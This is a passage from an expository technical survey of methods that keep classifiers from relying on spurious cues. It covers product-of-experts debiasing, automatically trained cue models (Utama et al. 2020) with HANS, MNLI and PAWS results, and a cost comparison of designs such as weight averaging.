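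In a sample of 20 reviews from the film archive, the name might predict the correct label for 18 and the wrong label for two. In ordinary training, the first update raises the weight on the name by $18 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 8$ units. With the product of experts, the first update leaves that weight unchanged, since $18 \times 0.1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0$. The weight on tone still rises, because tone predicts the correct label in all 20 reviews.

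Suppose one model uses only the cue and the other uses only the core features. If the cue and the core features are independent given the label, and the classes are balanced, the product of the two models' outputs gives the correct combined probability. The main model then does not need to learn the cue.

The method reduces reliance on an inherited cue but, in a small sample, increases the risk from chance cues. The two counterexamples now supply half of the first update, so any accidental feature of those two reviews has a large influence. By a standard formula for weighted samples, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 20 reviews provide about as much information as seven equally weighted ones.

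The method also needs counterexamples. If the name predicts the correct label in every review, the cue model gives that label a probability of 0.9 each time, so all the gradients shrink by the same factor at the start of training. The main model learns more slowly, but from the same mixture of tone and name as before.

An overconfident cue model can instead lead the main model to learn the opposite correlation. If the cue model gives the label suggested by the name a probability of 0.99, but that label is correct only 90% of the time, the main model does best by correcting for the overconfidence. It would treat Spielberg's name as evidence of a bad review, with log-odds of $\ln 9 - \ln 99 \approx -2.4$. This would help on counterexamples but could hurt everywhere else.

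### A cue model from a small sample

Early versions of this method required someone to identify the cue and build a model around it. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) removed this requirement in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. They reasoned that a model fine-tuned on little data would mostly learn superficial patterns, so it could serve as the cue model without anyone knowing what the patterns were.

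To test the idea, researchers added a code for one of the labels to 30% of the hypotheses in MNLI and controlled how often the code matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT got nearly every test pair right when the code matched and wrong when it didn't.

The cue model is the few-shot classifier in this design, and it is meant to fail. For the real tasks, it was trained on 2,000 random examples from MNLI or 500 from QQP, for three or four passes. The main model was then trained on the full datasets, each with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

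Ten cue models trained on different MNLI samples behaved similarly, except for one that never did better than chance. The others scored 79% to 85% on pairs that a simple word-overlap model got right and 56% to 59% on the rest. Chance accuracy is about 33%, so these models had learned something about the task as well as the cue. The method therefore gives less weight to some examples that the main model could have learned from.

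Utama and colleagues averaged five runs of the main model. On HANS, ordinary BERT scored 61.5%, a product of experts built around word overlap scored 67.9%, and the version with an automatically trained cue model scored 68.5%. On MNLI, the automatic version scored 80.7%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary BERT.

The results on question pairs are harder to interpret. The table shows F1 scores for each kind of pair.

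| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Product of experts, known cue | 84.3 | 91.4 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts, automatic cue model | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 |

Most of the rise from 17.6 to 69.4 on PAWS non-duplicates came from the model answering "duplicate" less often. Since about 28% of PAWS pairs are duplicates, the scores imply that ordinary BERT recognised nearly all the duplicates but only about 10% of the non-duplicates, while the automatic version recognised roughly 55% of the duplicates and 62% of the non-duplicates. The average of the two rates rose only from about 55% to 59%, and guessing would give 50%.

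Overcorrection may be part of the reason. Utama and colleagues chose cue models that were right on 60% to 70% of unseen examples but gave more than 90% of their answers a probability above 0.9, arguing that high confidence makes biased examples easier to identify. This overconfidence could lead the main model to treat word overlap as evidence against the label it usually accompanies.

To recover some in-distribution accuracy, they gradually weakened the cue model by raising its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8, then rescaling them. In the two-label example, this lowers 0.9 to about 0.85. The change recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lowered the HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. In a separate test of a related method on QQP, lowering the power to zero removed all of the benefit on PAWS, apparently because the main model could still pick up the cue at the end of training.

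*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the procedure by building the cue model from the main model's early layers and training both at once. It reports competitive results on challenge sets.

All of these language-model results predate 2025, and they are better evidence of how the training method works than of how much current models would gain from it. They are also hard to apply to few-shot learning. In the 2020 trial, the main model had hundreds of times as many examples as the cue model. Someone with only 16 reviews has no larger sample for training the main model, so both models would probably learn similar things.

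### Cost, knowledge and evidence

The designs require different things from the user. The last column gives the smallest labelled samples that the trials above used to test accuracy on counterexamples or shifted data.

| Design | Extra cost | What the user needs | Smallest sample tested under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis on fixed inputs | almost none | a sound estimate of the covariance | 16 in total, simulated data only |
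| Generative network | one pass per label for text; 200 passes per image for two labels | enough data to model the input | 4,795 images |
| Averaging weights | none in use | a pretrained model that can already attempt the task | 16 images per class |
| Averaging scores of two full networks | two passes per input | the same | full training sets |
| Product of experts, known cue | a cue model during training | knowledge of the cue, and counterexamples | hundreds of thousands of text pairs |
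| Product of experts, automatic cue model | a short extra training run | a much larger sample for the main model, with counterexamples | hundreds of thousands of text pairs |

Li and colleagues themselves say that generative classifiers, especially diffusion models, take an impractical amount of computation to run. A discriminant-analysis head on a frozen encoder avoids this problem because it needs only class averages and a covariance matrix. Unlabelled data could help estimate how the encoder's vectors vary, but without labels the estimate would mix variation within classes with differences between them.

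Weight averaging is the easiest design to try with a model such as CLIP, and the only one in the table with few-shot results on real data. Like the NFL regularisers, it depends on the pretrained model not relying on the spurious cue.
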